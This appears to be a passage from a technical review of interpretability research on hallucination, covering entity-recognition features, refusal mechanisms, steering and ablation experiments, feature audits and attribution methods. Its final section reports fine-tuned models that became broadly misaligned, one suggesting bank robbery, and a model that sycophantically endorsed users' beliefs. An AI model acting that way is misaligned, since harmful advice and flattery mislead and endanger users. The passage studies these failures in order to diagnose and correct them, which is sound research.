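Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base models, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants. They then steered the chat versions on 100 questions about unknown names. Increasing the unknown-entity feature's activation made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time, for all four types of name. Removing the feature's direction from every weight matrix that could write to it greatly reduced refusals.

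Raising the known-entity feature had a much smaller effect. It led the model to invent an answer about "Wilson Brown", a non-existent player it had previously refused to answer about, but it reduced refusals only slightly overall, and not at all in Llama. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an unknown-entity feature can cause refusals, but only modest evidence that a known-entity feature misfiring on an unfamiliar name causes a model to make things up.

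The interventions were also very large, with an added vector about twice as long as the activation vector. Ferrando and colleagues tested different steering strengths on Gemma 2 2B with a question about the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model. Without steering, the model answered Berlin. At a strength of 200 it refused, at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player (every player in the dataset played basketball), and at 1,200 its text began to break down. The researchers used strengths of 400 to 550, a range in which even a feature that usually produces refusals can lead the model to make something up.

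The features also affect recall. In these models, certain attention heads copy facts from the name to the place where the answer begins, and they attend more strongly to known names. Raising the unknown-entity feature weakened this attention even for famous people, and raising the known-entity feature strengthened it. To test whether any large change to the activations would do the same, the researchers compared each feature with ten random ones. The known-entity feature had a significantly larger effect in all ten comparisons for both Gemma models and in seven for Llama. The unknown-entity feature had a significantly larger effect in nine comparisons for Gemma 2 2B and all ten for Llama, but only one for Gemma 2 9B, where the second-best feature did so in nine. If the unknown-entity feature misfires on a familiar name, the model may fail to recall facts it has stored.

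In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder also found directions associated with invented facts about unknown names, and steering along them changed how models behaved.

### Refusal as the default

Researchers traced how an unfamiliar name leads to a refusal in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the invented name Michael Batkin. When they gave the model the start of a sentence about the sport he plays, without the chat format, it continued with "pickleball". In the chat format, it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him.

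Whether the model answers or refuses depends on a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to the chat format activate this group, which pushes the model towards refusing almost any question. Features for unfamiliar names add to this push. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress both the "can't answer" and the unfamiliar-name features, and the model outputs "Basketball".

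Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the chat format gives refusing a score of 3.0, the known-entity features subtract 1.2 from it for each unit of activation, and the best available guess scores 1.0. For Batkin, the activation is zero, so refusing scores 3.0 and the model refuses. For Jordan, the activation is 3.0, so the refusal score drops to −0.6 and the model answers. A name with an activation of 1.8 lowers the refusal score to 0.84, which is also below 1.0, so the model answers. It answers whether the guess comes from a stored fact or a vague association, because the calculation includes no check on the fact itself.

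False recognition seems to have caused one real error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image classification that he didn't write. Several of the features that had been active for Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed them strongly, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually refused. For a less well-known author, it had refused without any intervention. This is the most direct evidence for false recognition because the model made the mistake on its own, but it is only one example.

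Other interventions had mixed results. As predicted, raising the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name seemingly random sports, including chess. But raising the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not make it refuse, although the corresponding intervention nearly always worked in Gemma 2 2B. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' ordinary activations, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

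A smaller test, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, took 4,697 transcoder features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin and added them to the Batkin question. (A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but predicts a layer's output from its input.) The probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 8.7%, and to 12.5% at double strength. At five times the strength, it fell to 1.6%, and the top prediction was no longer a sport. The rise is weak evidence for false recognition, because such a large set probably includes features for basketball itself, and adding those would raise the probability directly, without making Batkin seem familiar.

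### A familiar name and a missing fact

The Karpathy error also points to a limit on using known-entity features to warn of errors. These features respond to the name, and a model may be able to give a film's director and year but not its screenwriter. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for features whose activations differ between right and wrong answers, leaving out questions that the model refused. The best such feature in a chat version of the earlier Gemma 2B predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it responds to statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation.

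Known and unknown names may also be harder to tell apart in specialised subjects. Experimenters tested Llama-3.1-8B on about 2,500 diseases and found no feature that was active almost exclusively on diseases the model didn't know. They used only two questions per disease, so they probably put some partly known diseases in the wrong group. Their hallucination classifiers, trained on features from another set of medical questions, were right only about 60% of the time.

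In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino repeated the search on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model released in 2026. The best single SAE feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814 (95% interval 0.731 to 0.898). A linear classifier on raw activations from the next layer reached 0.887 (0.823 to 0.941). Vicentino concludes that the SAE makes the signal easier to interpret, not more accurate. The classifier's estimate is 0.07 higher, and although the intervals overlap, that doesn't show the two methods perform equally well. Comparing them name by name would be a more sensitive test.

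Other comparisons had different results. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), a study of a speech transcription model, SAE features matched raw activations and sometimes did better, and 50 to 100 features were enough. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports a clear advantage for SAE features and links some of them to particular mistakes, such as a wrong number or a swapped name. An SAE may therefore help a detector, but the advantage depends on the model and the task.

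A simple detector on raw activations can look very strong when the methods it is compared with do badly. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared a linear and a nonlinear classifier with methods that ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the better classifier beat the best of these methods by at least 0.367 AUROC, and the nonlinear classifier gained at most 0.01 over the linear one. But none of the repeated-question methods exceeded 0.55, which is close to guessing. One of them, INSIDE, reached 0.66 on trivia questions in another study with a different model, so part of the gap may come from a setting that suits these methods badly.

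### Steering that made the answers worse

A recognition feature would be most useful if it could improve calibration, making a model answer when it knows a fact and refuse when it doesn't. Vicentino tested this on Qwen3.6-27B and found that steering with the best single feature had no effect on calibration. Ablating 200 features together, about 0.3% of the SAE's dictionary, had an effect four to eight standard deviations larger than ablating random sets of the same size.

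A language model then graded the answers, which the ablation had made worse. On names classed as known, the share of wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and the share of right ones fell from 8% to 0%. The remaining outputs, which presumably include refusals, fell from 30% to 23%, so the ablation turned both right answers and non-answers into made-up ones. The original 8% is surprisingly low for names the model supposedly knows, so the questions may have asked for facts it never had. If so, this experiment is a poor test of whether the features can protect correct answers.

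The result shows that counting refusals doesn't measure how often a model answers correctly, because a model that answers more often may only be making more things up. It doesn't rule out useful interventions. *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues) starts from steering directions that reflect a model's own knowledge and trains their benefit into the model, so nobody has to monitor and correct it while it runs.

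### Errors after training on new facts

A base model has no refusal to switch off, but it can still become less truthful. Researchers have long suspected that further training on facts a model doesn't know teaches it to make things up. In *MoRFI* (2026), Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas tested how such training affects SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model on seven equal-sized sets of questions and answers, with the share of unknown facts ranging from 0 to 100%.

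After long training only on facts already known to it, Llama answered 33.3% of the development questions correctly, compared with 17.8% after long training only on new facts. The corresponding figures were 36.0% and 19.1% for Gemma, and 31.9% and 15.7% for Mistral. The study counts every wrong answer as a hallucination because the models were not trained to refuse.

To find features connected with the decline, the researchers did the following:

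1. They averaged each feature's activation over the same questions in every trained version of a model.
2. They kept features whose average rose or fell steadily as the share of unknown facts grew.
3. They repeated this on 1,000 random resamples of the questions and kept only the features that were among the most changed every time.
4. They steered the worst version of the model with each remaining feature, up and down, and tuned the strength for the most helpful ones.

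Adjusting the best single feature raised Llama's accuracy from 17.8% to 23.8%, recovering 39% of the accuracy lost through training on unknown facts. The best features recovered 38% in Mistral and 21% in Gemma. Most of the benefit carried over to questions that the researchers hadn't used for tuning. Adjusting features with no trend mostly made accuracy worse, so the improvement depends on which feature is adjusted.

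The version trained only on known facts could also recall between 72% and 87% of the recovered facts. This suggests that the models still stored some facts they had lost access to. However, the recovered answers were mainly about countries, capitals and countries of origin. Such questions have few plausible answers, and two of Llama's most helpful features respond to places, so some of the gain could come from pushing the model towards naming a place. Comparing the recovered questions with other country questions would show whether the overlap with the version trained only on known facts is higher than expected.

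The direction of the best intervention is harder to explain. Llama's most helpful feature, number 21682, became less active as the share of unknown facts grew. If this drop had caused the errors, raising the feature should have helped, but the improvement to 23.8% came from lowering it even further. Mistral's best feature behaved the same way. Dimakopoulos and colleagues accept that the interventions don't return the model to its earlier state or establish how it forgot. The steady trend is a good way to shortlist features, but the improvement isn't evidence that the intervention reversed the damage.

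### Concepts in pure noise

False recognition requires a name that is partly familiar to the model. *From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph et al., 2025) studies inputs with little or no meaning, and proposes that models respond to them by activating additional concepts. The most extreme inputs were 1.3 million images made entirely of random pixels. The researchers ran these through CLIP's image encoder and trained a separate SAE on each layer's activations, so no photographs were used to train the SAEs.

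They then looked for the photographs that most activated each feature. A feature from layer 9 responded to snow-covered scenes and another to library shelves. Features from the last layer responded to elephants, cat faces and carved pumpkins. Two tests checked that these weren't lucky impressions:

- For **purity**, the researchers took the 16 photographs that activated a feature most, turned their labels into vectors with CLIP's text encoder, and averaged the cosine similarity between them. A feature passed if the average exceeded 0.75.
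- For **steerability**, they added the feature's direction to the activations of 32 unrelated photographs on which it was inactive. It passed only if CLIP then gave all 32 the feature's label.

A large share of the features passed the purity test, and a smaller number, mostly in early and middle layers, also passed the steerability test.

The purity score needs to be compared with scores for random directions. CLIP places similar pictures close together, so the photographs furthest along almost any direction may have something in common. Labels for unrelated things may also be fairly similar in CLIP's text space, which would make 0.75 less strict than it sounds. The steerability test is stricter because the direction has to change the output. But both tests measure only what a direction does with photographs, so they don't show that CLIP would describe random pixels as a library.

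### More features for scrambled inputs

In their other experiments, Suresh and colleagues trained SAEs on ordinary photographs and text, then scrambled the inputs. They cut photographs into squares and shuffled them, and shuffled blocks of words in the text for Pythia-160m, a small language model with 12 layers. The table gives the average number of active features in Pythia.

| Layer | Ordinary text | 30-word blocks shuffled | 6-word blocks shuffled | Single words shuffled |
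|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| 6 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 33.9 | 43.7 |
| 9 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 91.5 | 149.0 |
| 11 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 49.6 | 85.7 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 14.9 |

Finer shuffling activated more features from the middle of the network onwards. In Pythia, the increase was largest at layer 9 of 12 in absolute terms and at layer 11 in relative terms, where the number of active features nearly tripled. Both layers are closer to the end of the network than to the middle, where Suresh and colleagues locate the effect.

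The effect in CLIP was much smaller. With the smallest pieces, the number of active features at layer 6 rose from 966 to 1,004, or about 4%, and no other layer gained more than eight. Some of the additional features may also be responding correctly. This version of CLIP processes an image in squares 32 pixels wide, while the shuffled pieces were 28, 56 or 112 pixels wide, so the cuts fall inside CLIP's squares. They create sharp edges that weren't in the photograph, and a feature for edges should respond to them.

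### Does the model or the SAE add the features?

Scrambled inputs may produce activation vectors unlike any in the SAE's training data. The SAE may then need more features to approximate them, even if the model represents no additional concepts.

A change in the vector's length alone could change the number of active features. Suppose three features have readings of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 before the encoder subtracts an offset of 0.5 and sets negative results to zero. Only the first feature is active. If a scrambled input gives a vector with the same direction but twice the length, the readings are 1.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and all three features are active. The number of "concepts" has tripled, although the readings are in the same proportions. With an SAE that always keeps a fixed number of features, such as the one Vicentino used on Qwen, the count couldn't have changed.

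The CLIP figures are another reason for caution, because the SAE uses about 966 active features to describe each layer of 768 units. That isn't sparse, so it is doubtful whether each active feature stands for a concept. The SAEs for Pythia are much sparser, with 68 active features at layer 9 for a layer of the same width, and they also show a far larger increase. The evidence for over-activation therefore comes mainly from the language model.

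Reporting how accurately the SAEs reconstruct scrambled inputs would help show whether the extra features come from the model or the SAE. If the reconstruction is much worse than on ordinary text, the extra features may reflect the SAE's failure to represent unfamiliar input. Researchers could also train a new SAE on ordinary and scrambled text together and count the features again. If the increase remains, it more probably comes from the model, although a retrained SAE may also have different features. They could also check whether the extra features represent things that are absent from the input. For a scrambled recipe, a feature for football would be a hallucination, but a feature for flour or butter would not, because the recipe still contains those ingredients.

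A model with many active features doesn't necessarily make something up, either. In the small test on Gemma 2 2B, unknown names activated more features than known ones in all five English pairs. But in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an unfamiliar name activates features for unfamiliarity and for being unable to answer, and these lead to a refusal. Counting features can't distinguish these from features for invented details. In the earlier finding on prostate scans, by contrast, fewer features were active when the network failed.

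Suresh and colleagues did test whether the number of active features at layer 6 could predict CLIP's errors on ordinary photographs, and it reached an AUROC of 0.648. The pattern of active features reached 0.645. Both are well below the roughly 0.8 that CLIP's own confidence reached on the same collection of photographs in the studies described above. Shuffling increased CLIP's error rate but did not make the errors easier to predict.

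### Predicting an unfaithful summary

The link to hallucinations in text comes from a different experiment, in which Suresh and colleagues had Gemma 2B-IT summarise 1,006 articles. A separate model, HHEM-2.1, compared each summary with its article and scored the summary from 0 (fully supported) to 1 (hallucinated). The researchers then tried to predict this score from the SAE features that the article and the instruction had activated before Gemma began writing.

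For each of the 16,384 features in a layer, they took the highest activation at any token. With far more features than articles, an ordinary regression could fit the scores perfectly by chance, so they used partial least squares. This method first combines the features into a few weighted sums (here, four) that vary together with the score, then predicts the score from those sums. They tested it on articles that weren't used to fit it.

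The features at layer 11 predicted the scores best, accounting for 27% of the variation. Their predictions placed 73% of the summaries correctly above or below the median, compared with 50% for guessing. The features at layer 18 predicted the scores no better than chance.

The same method predicted wrong answers on three sets of questions. The table gives AUROCs by layer, along with the best of the other methods the researchers tried.

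| Features from | TriviaQA | CoQA | TruthfulQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.663 | 0.529 | 0.611 |
| Layer 7 | 0.656 | 0.526 | 0.589 |
| Layer 11 | 0.708 | 0.539 | 0.611 |
| Layer 13 | 0.701 | 0.539 | 0.607 |
| Layer 17 | 0.591 | 0.494 | 0.524 |
| Best other method | 0.689 | 0.664 | 0.500 |

On trivia questions, the SAE method does better than comparing the wording of several answers, but the difference is smaller than the variation between test runs. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, comparing the wording works much better. The SAE method is practical in that it needs no output from the model, but it does require labelled examples of failure.

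Layer 1 does nearly as well as layer 11 on two of the three sets and equals it on the third. Its features mostly depend on individual words, which later layers have not yet combined. If the middle layers caused hallucinations by adding concepts, we would expect them to outperform layer 1 by more. The method may instead detect which kinds of question are difficult. In the summary task, it could similarly be detecting long articles, which offer more tokens at which a feature can reach a high maximum and may also be harder to summarise faithfully. A regression on length alone would show how much of the 27% it explains.

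The regression also uses which features are active, not how many. It would work just as well if hallucinations came with unusually few active features, as long as they were always the same ones. It therefore supports the claim that activations can help predict hallucinations, but gives little evidence about whether over-activation causes them.

### Suppressing ten features

Suresh and colleagues selected the ten features at layer 11 that most influenced the prediction and set them to zero while Gemma processed the prompt. They added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that only these ten features changed. For the 252 summaries with the worst scores, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

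Some of the changes look like real corrections. In a summary about care for older people in Wales, the model had invented a completion date for a review, and the new summary omitted it. The original summary of an article about a teenager with cancer was a single sentence about staying positive, while the new one described his illness. The score for that summary improved by 0.74, but the original was more vague than made up, so a better score doesn't always mean fewer false statements.

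The experiment used the worst summaries, which had almost no room to get worse on a scale that ends at 1. An intervention that just made Gemma write a different summary would therefore also lower their average score. Suppressing ten random features would measure this effect, and testing the intervention on the other 754 articles would show whether it makes good summaries worse. The measure of influence also squares each feature's weight in the regression, so it selects features that predict faithful summaries as readily as those that predict unfaithful ones, and some of the ten suppressed features may have been helping Gemma stay faithful to the article.

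Features that reduce hallucinations in one model may not help much in another. In an experiment on three models that write chest X-ray reports, researchers suppressed some SAE features and boosted others as each model wrote, which raised a combined clinical score by 5.4%, 7.2% and 17.0%. The features worth boosting pointed in similar directions across the models, but those linked to hallucinations didn't, so the researchers had to find them separately for each model.

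## How can one tell whether a suspicious feature causes the failure?

Nobody has yet shown that the ten features suppressed in Gemma caused its unfaithful summaries. A May 2026 audit of GPT-2 tested a similar suspicion by removing a feature that was 56 times as active on failures as on successes. The feature's label suggested an explanation for the failures, but removing the feature did not correct any of them.

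### Forty-five prompts about keys

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, on 300 unfinished sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". A program built the sentences from 29 first names, eight places, eight objects and four sentence patterns. An answer counted as correct only if its first word was exactly the right name. GPT-2 small got 239 right, or 79.7%.

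The researchers ran the activation vectors entering layer 8 through a public SAE with 24,576 features and averaged each feature over the last three tokens of the prompt. They then ranked the features by Cohen's *d*,

$$d = \frac{\text{average on failures} - \text{average on successes}}{\text{standard deviation within the two groups}}.$$

Feature 17,491 ranked first. Its activation averaged 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes, a gap of 2.93 standard deviations. A language model had labelled it "references to cryptographic keys and key management concepts".

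One of the eight objects was "the keys", and the feature barely activated on prompts with any other object. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). One possible explanation, which Moghadasi and Ghaderi considered before testing it, is that the word activates a cryptography concept that interferes with the choice of name. But the cryptography label may be too narrow. Ait Hou and Hwa found that activations in language models often follow a word's form more than its sense, so the feature may simply respond to the word "keys".

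As a predictor, the feature adds nothing to the word itself. It was active on 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes, which matches the 45 prompts about keys. For a signal that is only on or off, the AUROC is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{42}{61} - \frac{3}{239}\right) = 0.838,$$

and a classifier trained on the feature's activation reached 0.839. Searching the prompt for "keys" would have worked equally well.

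### Three controls

Moghadasi and Ghaderi first removed the feature by subtracting its contribution from the activation vector at every token of the 45 prompts, then reran GPT-2. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen towards the 92.5% measured on the other prompts. Instead, it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. Accuracy on the other prompts didn't change.

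They also checked whether predicting the failures requires an SAE at all. They trained the same simple classifier on different inputs and tested it on prompts left out of training:

| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Top feature | 0.839 |
| Top 10 features | 0.837 |
| Top 20 features | 0.872 |
| Top 50 features | 0.920 |
| Top 100 features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Raw activations (768 units) | 0.929 |

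Raw activations did as well as the top 100 features, much as they were competitive with SAE features in the Qwen replication. They did so even though the comparison slightly favoured the SAE, because the researchers ranked its features on all 300 prompts, including the test prompts. The top ten features together did no better than the first alone, presumably because all ten respond to the same word. The gain from 20 features onwards must come largely from the 19 failures unrelated to keys.

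For the remaining control, they repeated the audit four times with newly generated prompts. In every run, including the original, GPT-2 failed on 75 to 93% of the prompts about keys. Feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original run. In the repeats, feature 7,536 ranked first twice, and features 10,960 and 19,149 once each.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that the word has a real effect, but that which feature it is attributed to depends on the prompts sampled. The three features that replaced feature 17,491 at the top in the reruns were already among the top five in the original run, with *d* between 2.78 and 2.90, so a few different prompts were enough to reorder them. The reruns therefore count against singling out feature 17,491, but they suggest that a group of features becomes active together, not that the audit finds unrelated features each time.

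### What the failed removal leaves open

The harm may be spread over that group, in which case removing one feature would leave the others to cause the same failure. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chat assistant's personas, reports that removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be tied to, though this was a preliminary check. By contrast, the test of Llama's Bible-verse units removed 500 units at once. An engineer could similarly remove the ten or twenty features that respond to "keys" and compare the result with that of removing equally active features that respond to "ball".

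GPT-2 may also have gone wrong before layer 8. The feature would then be a by-product, active because the word is in the prompt, while the error had already reached the last token by another route. One could test this by copying activation vectors from a prompt about a ball into the matching prompt about keys, one layer at a time. If copying restores the right name at layer 3 but not at layer 8, the cause lies between those layers.

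A more mundane possibility is that GPT-2 didn't choose the wrong name. The task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which compared only the scores of the two names. By that measure, GPT-2 small scored the right name higher in 99.3% of cases, although it gave that name an average probability of just 49%, with the rest going to other words. The audit's stricter rule counts any other first word as a failure, and an obvious word to follow "the keys to" is "the", as in "the keys to the car". The paper's sentence patterns also used "a" before the object, which makes such phrases less likely.

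Two findings fit this explanation. In the audit, a feature for granting or offering something to others was less than half as active on failures as on successes (1.19 against 2.75), which is expected if GPT-2 often treated "to" as part of a set phrase. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tried the task with new objects, including "a key", and scored it by comparing the names. The average preference for the right name was 3.47, close to the 3.73 for the original objects, though one of the seven new objects could still have caused problems without changing the average much. Moghadasi and Ghaderi published all of GPT-2's answers, so reading the 42 failures would settle the matter in minutes. If most begin with "the", the scoring rule produced the failure and no feature needs removing.

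### A removal test can miss a real cause

Even when a feature affects the output, removing it may not change the answers. Munigety trained a small SAE on layer 9 of the same model and found, for each of 16 names, a feature that was strongly active when that name was the right answer. Removing one of these features lowered the preference for its name by 0.67 on average and had almost no effect on other prompts. Yet removing fifteen together left 98.4% of the answers correct. Counting only correct answers would therefore have missed the drop in preference. The GPT-2 audit counted only correct answers, so it doesn't rule out a small effect of feature 17,491.

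Spare mechanisms are a known problem in this task. When Wang and colleagues removed the three attention heads that do most to copy the right name to the output, the model's preference for that name fell by only 5%, because other heads copied it instead.

In Munigety's study, the most selective features weren't the most influential. Two features were 321 and 165 times as active when their name was the answer as when it was the other name in the sentence, but removing them had the two smallest effects. Across ten features, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With so few features, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in eleven, so it is safer to conclude that selectivity is a poor guide to influence than that more selective features have smaller effects.

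Munigety then reworded the sentences, for example to "it was John who handed". The features remained nearly as active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and for one name it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A monitor based on these features would have worked equally well on both wordings, but removing them to change the output would have been much less effective on the reworded sentences.

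Steering partly avoids the problem of spare copies because it adds a signal instead of removing one of several. Here, one would raise feature 17,491 on prompts about a drink or a ball and see whether GPT-2 starts to fail. Ablation and steering can disagree completely. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network whose concepts were all known. Some concepts shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. The encoder sets negative values to zero, so an SAE feature aligned with one of these concepts stays at zero when the opposite concept is present, and ablating it then does nothing. Pushing the activation vector along the same direction, with the right sign, still had a strong and specific effect.

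### False discoveries among thousands of features

Among 24,576 features, some will differ between failures and successes by chance. With the usual threshold of 5%, about 1,230 features with no connection to failure would pass. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used the Holm correction, which requires the strongest result to reach a threshold of 0.05/24,576, the next 0.05/24,575, and so on until a result misses its threshold. This keeps the chance of one or more false discoveries below 5%. After the correction, 146 features passed.

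Such a strict rule may discard many real connections. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) instead limits the share of false discoveries among the features kept. Its method, knockoffs, gives every feature an artificial decoy, generated from the real activations, their correlations and random noise, without using the labels. Each decoy correlates with the other features as its original does, but it contains no information about the outcome beyond what the real features already provide.

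A regression then predicts the outcome from originals and decoys together, and each feature gets the score

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

where β<sub>*j*</sub> is the weight of the original and β̃<sub>*j*</sub> that of the decoy. A useful feature should beat its decoy clearly. A useless one should win or lose by the same margin equally often, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many of the large positive ones are luck. The threshold is the smallest *t* for which

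$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of features with } W_j \ge t} \le q,$$

where *q* is the share of false discoveries one is willing to accept on average. Suppose 50 features score at least 0.2 and four score −0.2 or lower. The ratio is 5/50, so a threshold of 0.2 is acceptable for *q* = 10%.

Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Of the 512 most active features, 129 passed at *q* = 10%, with a threshold of 0.158. By the formula, at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

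The paper treats the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but some of them may well carry information about the review, because the method limits false discoveries, not missed ones. The paper also calls the features with the most negative scores misleading, although the method assumes that chance produces such scores. The limit on false discoveries holds exactly only if the distribution of the activations is known. Enkhbayar assumed a bell curve, which is a rough approximation for features that are usually zero.

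Knockoffs would be difficult to use in the GPT-2 audit. This version needs more examples than features, so with 300 prompts one would have to discard almost 99% of the dictionary in advance. Also, when several features nearly duplicate each other, as those for "keys" seem to, a decoy that preserves all the correlations is almost identical to its original, which pushes *W* towards zero.

With enough prompts, feature 17,491 might still pass the knockoff test, and correctly so, because it does accompany failure. Knockoffs guard against coincidence, but they don't rule out that the same word both activates the feature and causes the failure. Enkhbayar accepts that association doesn't establish a cause.

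### Why a correlation doesn't determine an effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that ordinary prompts, however many, generally can't reveal what an intervention will do. Suppose two units always have the same activation and the output depends only on the second. Both correlate perfectly with the output. A regression on the first unit predicts that lowering it by 1 will lower the output by 1, but the real effect is zero. No prompt can expose the mistake, because the units never differ unless someone intervenes on one of them.

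The gradient does distinguish them, since the slope of the output is 1 for the second unit and 0 for the first. Guo and colleagues compared predictions from gradients and regressions on GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B. When removing a feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97% of cases, and the regression did so in 17 to 35%. The gap seems exaggerated because the regressions used only the last token, so they predicted no effect for features that were inactive there, which counted as a miss.

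On new prompts, removing sets of features chosen by gradient still changed the output more than removing sets chosen by correlation, in every combination of model and task. The gradient's advantage shrinks as interventions grow. When the researchers steered features by five times their highest observed activation, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half of the real effect in most cases.

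### Choosing features by their estimated effect

OpenAI used gradients to look for the causes of harmful answers. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) starts from a prompt and a bad answer *C* that the model gave. The loss *L* is the negative logarithm of the probability of that answer, so it rises when the answer becomes less likely.

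Let **a**<sub>*t*</sub> be the activation vector at token *t* of the prompt and **d**<sub>*i*</sub> the direction of feature *i*. The feature's reading is **a**<sub>*t*</sub> · **d**<sub>*i*</sub>. To measure what the feature contributes, one can replace this reading with its average over many prompts, **ā** · **d**<sub>*i*</sub>, and see how much the loss rises.

Attribution estimates this rise from the gradient **g**<sub>*t*</sub> of the loss with respect to **a**<sub>*t*</sub>. The slope of the loss along the feature's direction is **g**<sub>*t*</sub> · **d**<sub>*i*</sub>. If the slope stays constant, the change in loss is the slope times the change in the reading:

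$$\Delta L \approx (\mathbf{g}_t\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\,(\bar{\mathbf{a}}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i - \mathbf{a}_t\cdot\mathbf{d}_i) = -(\mathbf{g}_t\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{a}_t-\bar{\mathbf{a}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big).$$

The right-hand side is the attribution δ<sub>*i,t*</sub>. It is large if the feature is more active than usual and raising it would make the bad answer more likely. Suppose a feature for medical topics has an activation of 3.0, its average is 0.5 and the slope is −0.4. The attribution is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0, so setting the feature to its average would make the bad answer about 2.7 times less likely.

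That doesn't make the feature a suspect, because any answer to a medical question may depend on it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore take an acceptable answer *C*′ that the same model gave to the same prompt, and subtract its attribution. The activations on the prompt are the same for both answers, so only the gradients differ:

$$\delta_{i,t} - \delta'_{i,t} = -\big((\mathbf{g}_t-\mathbf{g}'_t)\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)\,\big((\mathbf{a}_t-\bar{\mathbf{a}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big).$$

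The attribution difference estimates how far removing the feature would shift the odds from the bad answer to the acceptable one. If the slope for the acceptable answer is −0.3, the medical feature's attribution to that answer is 0.75 and the difference is only 0.25. A feature for outrage might be just 1.0 above its average, with slopes of −0.5 for the bad answer and +0.3 for the acceptable one. Its attribution difference is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so it ranks well above the medical feature. The researchers average the differences over all prompt tokens and all pairs of answers, then keep the 100 highest-ranking features.

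The formula uses the plain reading along the direction and does not use the SAE's encoder. A feature can therefore get credit for another concept just because their directions overlap, as the bird direction did on the photograph of a tower crane. The slope may also not be constant, so the researchers checked the ranking by steering.

The method also suits the "keys" problem. One would compare the right name with the word GPT-2 produced, using two backward passes per prompt to rank all 24,576 features by how much each one shifts GPT-2 towards the wrong word.

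### Two misbehaving models

OpenAI's earlier method selected features by how much their activation changed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that had learned bad advice on one subject and then behaved badly on others. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The researchers picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activation had risen most after training, and steered each one. The feature with the strongest effect activated on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. This approach requires a healthy version of the model for comparison, and the features that change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour.

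Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the attribution difference on two models. The first had learned inaccurate health information and become broadly misaligned, and they took 35 pairs of misaligned and acceptable answers from it. The second sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they took 148 pairs from it. For each model, they compared the top 100 features by attribution difference with the top 100 by activation difference. They lowered each feature in the misbehaving model and raised it in a separate, well-behaved model, then had GPT-5 grade the new answers.

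In both cases, the attribution list contained more features that could move the behaviour in either direction, and the average effect was larger. This fairly strongly supports choosing features by their effect, because steering tests them on newly generated answers rather than on the pairs used to choose them. Other papers, including *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), have also found that activation statistics alone are a poor way to choose features for steering.

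The same feature ranked first by attribution difference in both models. Raising it also produced the largest increase in bad behaviour of any feature on either list, 53% for misalignment and 40% for undue validation. The feature can therefore cause both failures in a model that otherwise behaves well. Lowering it tests the separate question of whether the misbehaving models depended on it.

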